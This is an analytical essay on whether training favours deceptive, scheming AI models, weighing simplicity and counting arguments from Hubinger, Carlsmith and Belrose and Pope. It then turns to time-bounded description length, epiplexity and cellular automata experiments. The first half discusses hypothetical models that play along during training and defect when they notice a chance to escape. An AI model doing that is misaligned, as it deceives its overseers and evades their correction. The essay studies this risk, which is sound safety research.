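Adding up all the possible deceptive goals, as in the analogy with the many Pascals, can't raise these odds any further, because the prior weights of all goals sum to at most 1. If the aligned goal has a weight of 2^−50, the deceptive goals together have at most 2^50 times that weight.

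Which column matters depends on why training favours simple models. If training resembles drawing programs from a simplicity prior until one fits the data, we should count bits, and the last column applies. The evidence that real training behaves like this comes mostly from small networks and crude measures of complexity. Carlsmith finds it more convincing that training favours simpler algorithms because they free parameters that the network can use to perform better. In that case only the share of capacity matters. Saving 50 parameters in a trillion-parameter network is then like adding 50 more, which would improve performance too little to detect.

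Under the strict prior, the world-model's size doesn't affect the odds. If the benefit instead comes from freed parameters, a larger world-model makes the goal matter less, because the same 50 parameters are a smaller share of the total.

Carlsmith compared the parameters a deceptive model could save with the extra computation it would need. He considered a network that performs fewer than 10,000 sequential steps for each input and needs at least ten of them to decide to play along with training. Those ten steps are about 0.1 per cent of its computation, a thousand times the 0.0001 per cent of its parameters that it could save by leaving a concept like honesty out of its goal. He concluded that the extra computation probably outweighs the saving in parameters, though he called the calculation "very initial and hazy".

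His conclusion doesn't carry over to a simplicity prior with a mild penalty for computation. If the prior adds log₂ t bits for a run of t steps, 0.1 per cent more steps add only about 0.0014 bits, far less than even the 13 bits in the table's first row. The comparison makes sense only if computation matters because it improves performance.

Performance could matter a great deal, however, because small losses add up over a long training run. Suppose the time spent on scheming made a model's predictions worse by a billionth of a bit per token. Over the 300 billion tokens on which OpenAI trained GPT-3, this would add 300 bits to the model's total length under a two-part code, six times the largest saving in the table. Hubinger excludes this by assuming that every candidate performs perfectly. Real models don't perform perfectly, so the argument may fail for them even if its treatment of description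 length is right.

Carlsmith makes a similar point about counting goals. If there were 2^100 deceptive goals for every aligned one, and each step of gradient descent could at least halve the remaining possibilities, 100 extra steps would overcome the difference. A large training run may have more than a million steps, but they help only if the aligned model performs at least slightly better.

A change of programming language could also reverse a difference of about fifty bits. Listing the concepts in another order would change which goals have short pointers. Hubinger said he didn't know how large the gap was. He described it as the number of bits we are "underwater", and thought that 10 bits might be manageable, perhaps by training several models and combining them. If the gap were 10,000 bits, developers might have to rebuild their training methods from scratch. If Carlsmith's estimate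 is roughly right, the gap is much closer to 10 bits than to 10,000.

### Goals that are not a single concept

The estimate is low partly because it assumes that the designers' goal is one of the concepts on the list. evhub and colleagues argue that "satisfy human preferences" is not so easy to specify, even with a perfect world-model, because the model also needs a rule for working out those preferences from facts about the world. In his talk, Hubinger listed things a pointer might pick out by mistake, such as what a computer has recorded, what a particular person says, or what Bob, the head of the company, says. These usually agree, but sufficiently varied training would include cases where they don't. If getting the pointer right took ten choices among four options each, it would add 20 bits. A thousand such choices would add 2,000 bits, and a change of programming language would be unlikely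 to reverse that.

Predicting text is at the other extreme. According to evhub and colleagues, nearly all the complexity of predicting the next token lies in modelling the world, and the goal of predicting well adds almost no complexity. A deceptive model would then have little or no simplicity advantage over a model that just aims to predict well. Carlsmith is unsure why this goal should be much simpler than getting a high reward, the goal many other training methods would encourage.

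A predictor also needs what evhub and colleagues call a "camera", a way to pick out the part of the world its data come from, such as whatever appeared on certain websites between 2015 and 2022. But a deceptive model needs a camera too. If its goal is paperclips, it needs a way to count them in any situation it considers. Evhub and colleagues therefore think the comparison depends mainly on which camera is simpler to describe, and they suggest collecting training data as straightforwardly as possible.

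### How exactly the world-models must match

The world-model cancels out of the odds only if both models can use the same one. Fifty bits is less than a hundred-millionth of a 7-billion-bit world-model. If deception required even a millionth more knowledge, that would add 7,000 bits, and the deceptive model would be by far the more complex of the two.

We can construct a deceptive model by replacing the simplest aligned model's goal with a deceptive one. The two models are then the same except for the goal, though two separately trained networks wouldn't have to match so closely. If the new model still performs perfectly, the simplest deceptive model can't be longer than it. To resist the argument, a critic has to name something that the deceptive model needs and the aligned model doesn't.

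A deceptive model might need knowledge of the training process that an honest model does not. Hubinger replied that any capable model will have this knowledge, because predicting machine learning papers requires knowing how training works, and acting in the world requires some understanding of one's own situation. This seems plausible for general knowledge, but it is less obvious that an honest model would also need to know which of its actions nobody checks.

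The other possibility is that deceptive reasoning needs extra machinery. Carlsmith suggests that reasoning about rewards and when to defect could need its own parameters, especially if the model's pursuit of goals is "messy", with no clear separation between the goal and the skills that serve it. Even a small amount of this machinery could change the answer. At 3 bits per token, a special-purpose instruction of only 20 tokens takes 60 bits, which is more than the 50-bit advantage.

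### Whether trained models have a separate goal

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reject the division into three parts. They argue that training a whole network for one task generally works better than building it from reusable modules. A planner that can serve any goal has to keep information its present goal doesn't need, and it can't take the shortcuts available to a specialised system. They expect trained models to consist of many habits that different situations activate. Such a model would have no particular place where one goal could be swapped for another, even though people may find it convenient to say that it has a goal.

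They add that an explicit goal may not explain much even where one exists. They imagine a hospital system in which a language model proposes many plans for an operation, and a second model picks the one it rates least likely to lead to a malpractice lawsuit. With enough proposals, the system would find plans that fool the second model, such as having the staff clean the operating theatre for ever and never operate. It wouldn't start blackmailing the hospital's managers to prevent lawsuits.

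This objection is serious for the argument as a prediction about training, but weaker against the calculation of description length, as AlphaZero shows. The aim of winning influences nearly everything in AlphaZero's network, and no separate part of the network stores it. If the rules said that the player who gets checkmated wins, training would produce very different weights, but the program that generates the weights would change by only a few bits. Two networks can therefore have very different weights and nearly the same description length. However, gradient descent adjusts the weights and doesn't compare the programs that could generate them, so a small difference in description length may not affect which network it finds.

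### Search on a fixed budget

Hubinger's division also assumes that a capable model searches among possible actions for one that serves its goal. The usual reason to expect this is that a search procedure and a goal can compress a very long list of good responses to every situation into a short description. When running time is unlimited, search is often the shortest program for a task. For example, one of the shortest programs for sorting a list shuffles it at random until it is in order, which for 20 items takes about 2.4 × 10^18 shuffles on average.

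Gradient descent looks for the weights that make the best use of a network's fixed number of layers and fixed amount of memory. Computation used to consider bad options can't be used to improve the answer directly. Training may therefore favour a large collection of rules of thumb, even though a search would have a much shorter description. Chess networks that play at grandmaster level without looking ahead show how good such rules can get. Search is worth the computation in some tasks, such as finding a way through random mazes, where no rule of thumb helps.

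The preference for compact search may come from human programmers, who write short programs to save their own time rather than the computer's. Evolution also favored compactness, because a genome can hold only a limited amount of information. Networks with billions of spare parameters don't have this limit.

This objection has less force for a language model that can write out thousands of intermediate steps before it answers, because the number of layers no longer limits how many steps of reasoning it can do in sequence. It can therefore evaluate one plan after another. The objection also doesn't rule out every kind of goal-directed behaviour, since a thermostat keeps a room near a target temperature without comparing any plans. But if a model mostly applies rules of thumb, it may have no single goal whose description length we could compare with that of another goal.

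### An argument that seems to prove too much

Belrose and Pope also object that the same style of reasoning leads to false conclusions elsewhere. They consider a network that learns to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible problems, and almost all the functions that fit the examples get the other problems wrong. If every function that fits the examples were equally likely, we would expect the network to fail on new problems, but networks do learn to add. In their similar parody of the simplicity argument, a network that memorises its examples could give the same answer to every other problem, which is simpler than adding, so training should prefer it.

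The parody of the simplicity argument fails once we count the bits. There are 19,999 possible sums, so each memorised answer takes about 14.3 bits, and all 992 take about 14,200. A program for addition might take a few hundred bits. A simplicity prior therefore favours the network that adds over the one that memorises, by a factor of more than 2^13,000. Unlike the memorising network, a deceptive model doesn't need a list of answers, because it works out the right behaviour whenever it needs to, as an honest model does.

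The parody of the counting argument fails because it weights every function equally. A commenter on the essay points out that if we count programs instead, simple functions get more weight, as they do under a simplicity prior.

Belrose and Pope also cite evidence about the actual biases of training. Networks tend to learn functions that change little when their inputs change slightly, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour completely when it notices some subtle sign that it can escape. A training bias towards smooth functions would therefore count against schemers, even though smoothness is not the same as a short description. Belrose and Pope put the chance of scheming arising on its own at perhaps 0.1 per cent or less, compared with Carlsmith's 25 per cent.

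*counting arguments in ai safety* (2026) compares the dispute to Bertrand's paradox, which concerns the chance that a random straight line across a circle is longer than a side of an equilateral triangle whose corners touch the circle's edge. The chance is 1/3 if we choose the line's two endpoints at random, 1/2 if we choose its midpoint at random along a radius, and 1/4 if we choose its midpoint at random anywhere inside the circle. There is no single correct answer until we specify how the line is chosen. Similarly, the share of AI systems with friendly goals depends on whether we choose goals, weights, or something else at random.

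In the discussion below the essay, a commenter proposed picking goals as strings of bits and giving shorter strings more weight. The essay's author replied that there is probably no single correct way to encode a goal. A description's length depends on the computer chosen to read it, and this matters most for small differences like Carlsmith's 50 bits. The author still accepts that counting provides some evidence, but less the further the counting method is from how training works. For example, most possible genomes for an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse might produce no legs, yet evolution has readily produced intelligent animals with legs.

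### Why simple world-models don't imply simple goals

We should expect training to find simple world-models because the world has regularities, and a model that captures them predicts better. Carlsmith points out that this reason doesn't apply to goals. Unless there are objective moral truths, there is no true goal for a model to discover, so a simpler goal isn't more accurate. Training might still produce simple goals because of a general bias toward simplicity, but the success of simple theories in science isn't evidence for that bias.

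Carlsmith, in *Simplicity arguments*, supposes that "maximize hydrogen" is the simplest possible long-term goal for a model with a detailed world-model. If the simplicity bias were strong, training should then produce a model with that goal, even if its tasks were all about gold coins and hydrogen never came up. Carlsmith finds this hard to believe. The bias might not have this result if concepts that come up often in training have shorter pointers, but then the pointer to the designers' goal would be shorter too, because that goal comes up more than almost anything else.

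A commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay describes a much simpler case, a 2023 experiment in which Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to collect a coin in a video game. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to go right instead of looking for the coin. Simplicity may have favoured the wrong goal at first, but placing the coin at random in just a couple of per cent of the training levels separated the two goals and was enough to correct the mistake. A deceptive model would get those levels right as well, because it would collect the coin wherever the designers put it. The experiment is therefore encouraging about ordinary mistakes in a model's goals, but it provides little evidence about deception because the agent was incapable of it.

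### What a larger world-model changes

A larger world-model only slightly increases the number of bits needed to point to a goal. Doubling the number of concepts adds one bit to the average pointer, so a pointer into a model with a thousand times as many concepts needs about ten more bits.

The contents of the world-model matter more than its length. A world-model consisting only of the laws of physics and an early state of the universe could be very short, but a goal that involved people would have to include directions for finding them. A world-model that includes human concepts may be billions of bits longer, but the same goal takes far fewer bits to add. A longer world-model can therefore reduce the simplicity advantage of deception, because a short pointer is then enough to specify the designers' goal.

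A detailed world-model also makes deception possible, since a model that doesn't know it is in training has no reason to pretend. evhub and colleagues expect this knowledge to come later in models that only predict text, because it helps them less than it helps a model that acts in the world. An honest model needs the same knowledge for many useful jobs, such as helping researchers train the next model, so finding it would show that a model could deceive its designers, but not that it wanted to.

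## Cellular automata under a time limit: when a fast predictor is longer than the rule

A world-model is useful only if the agent can get answers from it in time. An agent that wants to know whether it will rain tomorrow needs a forecast today. It can't run the program that generates the universe, however short that program is, so it needs a model that runs quickly on the computer it has. A fast model may need a much longer description than the rule whose results it predicts. This is the tightest limit on the claim that a large world-model need not have a long description.

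### Two-part codes with a deadline

An ordinary two-part code allows any program as the model, however slow. Finzi and colleagues allow only programs that finish within T steps. In that time a program must be able to calculate the probability of any possible data, and also to draw random samples from the same distribution. Among these programs, they choose the P with the smallest value of

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

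where E means the average over the data X that the source might produce. For the chosen program, the first term, its length, is the epiplexity of the data and the second is their time-bounded entropy. Epiplexity is roughly the structure that an observer with limited time can use, and the entropy is whatever still looks random to that observer.

Suppose only three programs are worth considering for a million bits of data. The first is 500 bits long and predicts every bit, but takes 10^15 steps. The second is 20,000 bits long, takes 10^9 steps and leaves 300,000 bits unexplained. The third treats the data as coin flips, so it is 50 bits long and takes 10^6 steps, but leaves all million bits unexplained. The epiplexity is the length of the program that finishes within the time limit and has the smallest total of program length plus unexplained bits. It is 500 bits with unlimited time, 20,000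 bits with a limit of 10^12 steps, and 50 bits with a limit of 10^7 steps. Allowing more time can therefore make the selected program longer or shorter, though it never increases the smallest total.

The Kolmogorov complexity of these data is at most about 500 bits plus a constant, whatever the time limit. Kolmogorov complexity also doesn't separate structure from noise. A million real coin flips almost certainly have a Kolmogorov complexity of about a million bits, but their epiplexity is tiny, because the best model of them is just a fair coin.

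### Three rules of the same length

To test this on simple worlds, Finzi and colleagues trained language models to predict elementary cellular automata, the family that includes Rule 30. Each model saw a row of 64 cells and had to predict the row 48 steps later. The starting rows came from running the rule for 1,000 steps on random cells, which removed untypical early behaviour. The models had one to nine layers. The data to be encoded came to 100 million tokens, counting only the final rows, or about 1.6 million rows at one token per cell. The team measured each model's description length with requential coding, the method Qiu and colleagues use to describe a network without sending its weights or the training data.

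They compared Rules 15, 30 and 54. Under Rule 15, each cell takes the opposite of its left neighbour's colour. After 48 steps the reversals cancel out, so the final row is the first row moved 48 places to the right. Under Rule 30, a cell turns black if exactly one of two things is true: its left neighbour is black, or at least one of the cell itself and its right neighbour is black. Rule 54 is the same with the cell and its left neighbour exchanged, so a cell turns black if either it is black or at least one of its neighbours is, but not both.

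| Rule | What happened to the loss | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | fell quickly, then levelled off | low | low |
| 30 | did not improve | high | low |
| 54 | kept falling slowly with more computation | medium | high |

The models learned Rule 15 almost at once and learned nothing useful about Rule 30. They kept learning only on Rule 54. *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) likewise associates high epiplexity with a large, prolonged fall in loss.

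Kolmogorov complexity can't explain the difference. Given the starting rows, a program can produce the exact final rows for any of the three rules using 8 bits for the rule, about 6 for the number 48, and a fixed interpreter. Yet a network needed a much longer description than this program to predict Rule 54 even partially.

The time limit alone doesn't explain the result either. Running any of these rules directly takes 48 × 64 = 3,072 cell updates per row. The smallest network in the experiment, with one layer and a width of 16, has about 3,000 weights in that layer. It needs about 6,000 operations per token, or nearly 400,000 to produce a row, so any time limit that allows the network also allows the direct simulation. Under the formal definition, which considers all programs, the data from all three rules would have an epiplexity of perhaps a few hundred bits and almost no entropy.

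The experiment therefore measured what a transformer can learn when it has to give the final row in one go. Finzi and colleagues allow for this reading. They note that the definition could cover only the models that a particular training method can reach with a particular kind of network, and they list their fixed architecture as a possible source of error. The result still matters for agents whose world-models are trained networks, but it doesn't show that every fast predictor of Rule 54 has to be long.

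### Letting the network take smaller steps

A second experiment supports this interpretation. Models had to predict the state of Rule 54 after 64 steps, and some could write out intermediate rows. A model that wrote 16 rows only had to advance the automaton four steps at a time. The extra rows counted towards both the time and the length of the code.

With little computation, the models that jumped straight to the answer did better. As computation increased, they also became longer, probably because they were learning more of the patterns that Rule 54 produces. Above a certain amount of computation, the 16-row model gave the shorter total length, and the epiplexity dropped sharply. Finzi and colleagues think this model had probably learned to run the rule itself. Writing out two, four or eight rows gave no advantage. Even with eight, each jump covered eight steps, and the saving was probably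 too small to offset the extra rows.

The longer description substituted for computation, and it became unnecessary once the models had enough compute to apply the rule repeatedly. Finzi and colleagues don't expect this to happen often with text or images. Much simpler programs for such data may exist, perhaps ones that simulate the laws of physics, but they would probably take more computation than any physical observer could perform. In practice, more computation usually lets a model learn more structure from natural data, which makes the model longer.

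### What an observer learns from the Game of Life

Conway's Game of Life is a cellular automaton on a two-dimensional grid. A live cell survives if it has two or three live neighbours, and a dead cell comes to life if it has exactly three. Eighteen bits can specify this rule, one for each combination of a cell's state and its number of live neighbours, from zero to eight.

The rule has no terms for objects, but running it produces many. Some patterns stay still and others repeat. A glider is a pattern of five live cells that moves one cell diagonally every four steps, and a glider gun produces an endless stream of them. Suppose a board of a million cells contains only one glider. Running the rule for 1,000 steps takes a billion cell updates. An observer who knows about gliders can divide 1,000 by 4 to find that the glider moves 250 cells diagonally.

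An observer has to know more to use this shortcut than to apply the rule. The observer has to recognise a glider, know its speed, and know what happens when it hits something else. Every new kind of object or collision adds to the description. All this knowledge follows from the rule, so it adds almost nothing to the Kolmogorov complexity, but an observer without time to work it out has to store it.

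Finzi and colleagues use this to define emergence. They compare two observers, one with much more time than the other, as the board grows. A system is emergent if the observers need models of about the same length to predict one step, but the gap between the lengths grows without limit when the observers predict many steps. Finzi and colleagues suspect that the Game of Life meets this definition, because a larger board has room for more kinds of pattern. They haven't proved it, and they expect a proof to be difficult because small changes to the rule can destroy the patterns.

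An observer can sometimes learn the distribution of outcomes even when individual outcomes are unpredictable. The three short Lorenz equations have chaotic solutions, in which small errors grow exponentially. Finzi and colleagues trained a language model to predict a state so far ahead that any initial error would have grown by a factor of about 10^13. Knowing the starting point to 10 bits of precision made almost no difference to the model's predictions. But the model did learn roughly how often the system visits each region, a distribution shaped like a butterfly. An agent's world-model could similarly describe the climate well without being able to predict the weather a year from now.

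### Generating and predicting

A program that generates data has an advantage over an agent because it starts with the causes. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave the example of a murder mystery that reveals the killer near the end. A reader has to predict the name from the clues, but the author may have chosen the killer first and written the clues to fit.

Finzi and colleagues created a similar problem with Rule 30. They ran it for only four steps on 32 cells, which a network can learn to do, but hid up to five of the starting cells. Hiding h cells leaves 2^h possible starting rows. The networks eventually reached the best possible loss, h bits per row, but the computation they needed grew exponentially with h. This is consistent with the networks trying every possible starting row and discarding those that conflict with the cells seen so far. Epiplexity also grew with h. The program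 that generated the data doesn't need to search through starting rows, because it only runs the rule and deletes some cells.

In another test, the sequences used eight symbols, and a table gave the probability that each symbol would follow any other. When the network saw only part of the table, it learned to use the probabilities it had and to estimate the missing ones by counting how often each symbol had followed another earlier in the sequence. The program that generated the sequences never had to estimate anything. The epiplexity was higher when part of the table was missing than when the network had all or none of it, because the network needed both methods only in that case.

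Without a time limit, a predictor need be at most a constant longer than the generating program, because it can try every possible cause, run the generator on each, and keep the causes whose outputs match the observations. With a time limit, it may need a cleverer method, which may take many more bits to describe. Finzi and colleagues think there is probably no constant limit on this extra length, even if the predictor has more time than the generator, but this is a conjecture.

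The order of the training data can matter for the same reason. Finzi and colleagues trained models on chess games with either the moves or the final position first. Both versions contain the same information, and a short program can turn one into the other, but guessing the moves from the position is harder than working out the position from the moves. Given enough computation, the models that saw the position first had higher epiplexity and left more of the data unexplained. After further training, they were also better at judging who was winning.

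### A short seed that looks like noise

The strongest theoretical result concerns pseudorandom generators, such as one that supplies AlphaZero's random numbers from a short seed. By definition, no polynomial-time test can tell a secure generator's output from real coin flips, except with a negligible advantage ε. (An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of its input.) If the output is n bits long, Finzi and colleagues prove that, for any polynomial-time observer who doesn't know the seed,

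n − 2 − nε < time-bounded entropy ≤ n + c

epiplexity ≤ c + nε

where c is a constant. The output therefore looks almost completely random, and the observer finds almost no structure in it.

The proof turns any good predictor into a test for randomness. Suppose a fast program can encode an n-bit string in n − t bits or fewer. It must then give that string a probability of at least 2^−(n−t). Probabilities sum to 1, so the program can compress at most 2^(n−t) strings this much, and a truly random n-bit string is one of them with probability at most 2^−t. If the generator produced such strings noticeably more often, the program could quickly distinguish its output from random strings, which is impossible if the generator is secure. Summing these probabilities over t shows that the program saves at most about one bit on average, plus nε.

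For example, suppose a 10,000-bit program stretches a 256-bit seed into a million bits. The output has a Kolmogorov complexity of at most about 10,300 bits, plus a constant. If the generator is secure at this size, an observer without the seed still needs nearly a million bits to describe the output. The theorem can't guarantee that security, because it concerns what happens as seeds get longer.

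The theorem still allows the string to have a short, fast model, which is the generator with the string's seed written into it. A simplicity prior gives this program far more weight than a listing of all million bits. The observer's problem is finding it, since there are 2^256 possible seeds and no known method is much faster than trying them all. The best model the observer can find is also short, but it is useless for prediction because it treats each bit as a coin flip.

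A short program for the world therefore doesn't guarantee a short program for a usable world-model. The short program may be too slow, as it is for a large board in the Game of Life, and then the agent may need a longer model. Or it may be fast but depend on a seed that the agent can't discover, and then the agent may have to treat most of what it sees as noise.

But this doesn't prove that usable world-models are long. Finzi and colleagues prove that, for some data sources, epiplexity grows at least as fast as log n, where n is the length of the data. For a million bits of data, log₂ n is about 20. They describe this as a very modest amount of structure, far below what they estimate for real text. Their evidence that fast models need long descriptions therefore comes mainly from experiments with neural networks.

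### The unproved assumption

Secure pseudorandom generators exist only if one-way functions do. A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to reverse. Multiplying two large prime numbers is a likely example, since computers can do it quickly but no known method lets an ordinary computer quickly recover the primes from their product. According to Quanta Magazine's *Researchers Identify ‘Master Problem’ Underlying All Cryptography* (2022), cryptographers have many candidates but have never proved that any of them is one-way, and secure cryptography is impossible if one-way functions don't exist.

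A proof would also settle whether P equals NP, meaning whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. If P equaled NP, a computer could quickly reverse any function that is easy to compute. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced faster algorithms for 3-SAT, a central problem in this area, but Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* explains that these algorithms do not resolve P versus NP.

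Liu and Pass (2020), in *On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity*, proved that the assumption is equivalent to one about the length of the shortest program that prints a string within a set time. A computer can always find this length by trying every program, but only very slowly. One-way functions exist if and only if no fast algorithm can find the length for nearly all strings. So if a fast algorithm could tell how far nearly any string can be compressed under a time limit, there would be no secure pseudorandom generators, and the theorem about them would apply to nothing.

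The assumption also affects the symmetry of information, the theorem behind the prequential estimate of a model's length. *One-Way Functions and Polynomial Time Dimension* (2024) cites a proof that this theorem fails under a time limit if one-way functions exist, so the order in which we describe two things can affect the total length. For example, someone who knows two primes needs no further bits to learn their product, but someone who knows only the product may need more bits to learn the primes, because factoring could take too long.

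### Building the fast model first

A defender of the original claim can reply that the agent can be described by a short program that builds its model, rather than by the finished model. The program could take a long time to build a large model and then use it to answer questions quickly, as AlphaZero's training program did for chess.

Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, proved a general version of this reply. Given an exact definition of a problem, his algorithm spends a tenth of its time going through all possible proofs, looking for programs that provably solve the problem within a known time. It spends another tenth calculating those time limits for the question at hand, and the rest running whichever program currently looks fastest. For any program p that provably solves the problem, the algorithm takes at most

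5·t(x) + d·(time to calculate t(x)) + c

steps, where t(x) is the proven time limit for p on question x, and c and d don't depend on the question. The algorithm contains only the definition of the problem and a fixed search procedure, so its description can be short even if p is very long. Hutter concludes that the fastest program for a function is also among the shortest that provably compute it, and that longer programs can save only a finite number of steps.

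That finite number can be enormous, because the constant c grows exponentially with the length of the proof that p works. By Hutter's formula, a proof of only 1,000 bits makes c more than 10^302 steps. An agent would never finish the search, so in practice a longer program can still be much faster. The theorem also requires an exact definition of the problem, which an agent learning about the world from observations doesn't have.

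Whether the reply works therefore depends on which computation the time limit covers. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026) uses a version of epiplexity that limits the number of parameters and the time a model takes to answer. If the only limit were on answering time, and not on stored parameters, a short program could take any amount of time to build its model. Finzi and colleagues instead set one limit for training and use combined. They estimate the total as 6ND + 2NM operations for a network with N parameters that trains on D tokens and then encodes M tokens. If D and M are equal, training takes three-quarters of the operations. They argue that a limit on answering time alone can favour models that would need infinite data or computation to train.

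### Trading bits for time with a lookup table

Rule 30's list of eight colours is a small lookup table that gives a cell's next colour from three cells. A larger table would make the description longer but could save time by advancing several steps at once. After s steps, a cell's colour depends on 2s + 1 cells of the original row, so a table for s steps needs 2^(2s+1) one-bit entries. The figures below are for 48 steps on a row of 64 cells whose ends are joined.

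| Steps covered by each lookup | Bits in the table | Lookups to predict the whole row |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 3,072 |
| 4 | 512 | 768 |
| 8 | 131,072 | 384 |
| 12 | about 34 million | 256 |
| 24 | about 5.6 × 10^14 | 128 |
| 48 | about 1.8 × 10^19 | 64 |

In the last row, the formula would require 97 cells, but the ring has only 64, so the lookup table has one entry for each of the 2^64 possible rings. Prediction with this table is 48 times faster than with the rule, but the table takes about 1.8 × 10^19 extra bits.

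If we ranked these programs only by speed, the largest table would rank first. But such a ranking can't be a prior. We can add any number of unused entries to a table without slowing it down, so infinitely many programs are equally fast, and their equal weights couldn't sum to 1. Any workable prior also has to penalise length. A speed prior that adds log₂ t bits to a program's length for a run of t steps gives the 8-bit rule much more weight, because answering 48 times faster saves only about 5.6 bits.

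A strict deadline has a very different effect from this mild penalty. An agent limited to 500 lookups per question can't run the rule directly, and the eight-step table is the shortest of those listed that is fast enough. If the deadline covers only answering, the agent's program can contain the 8-bit rule and a few instructions for filling in the table before the first question arrives. The table has 131,072 bits, but this program is a short description of it.

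If the same allowance must also cover building the table, the result depends on how many questions the agent will face. Running the rule to fill in each entry takes 64 updates, or about 8.4 million for the whole table. With 1,000 questions, the total allowance is only 500,000 lookups, so the program has to contain the table from the start, and the description is more than 131,072 bits long. With 100,000 questions, the allowance is 50 million. Building the table and answering every question then takes about 46.8 million, so the short program is fast enough again. A faster way to fill in the table would let the short program succeed with fewer questions, but an agent with only a few questions to answer would still have to start with the table.
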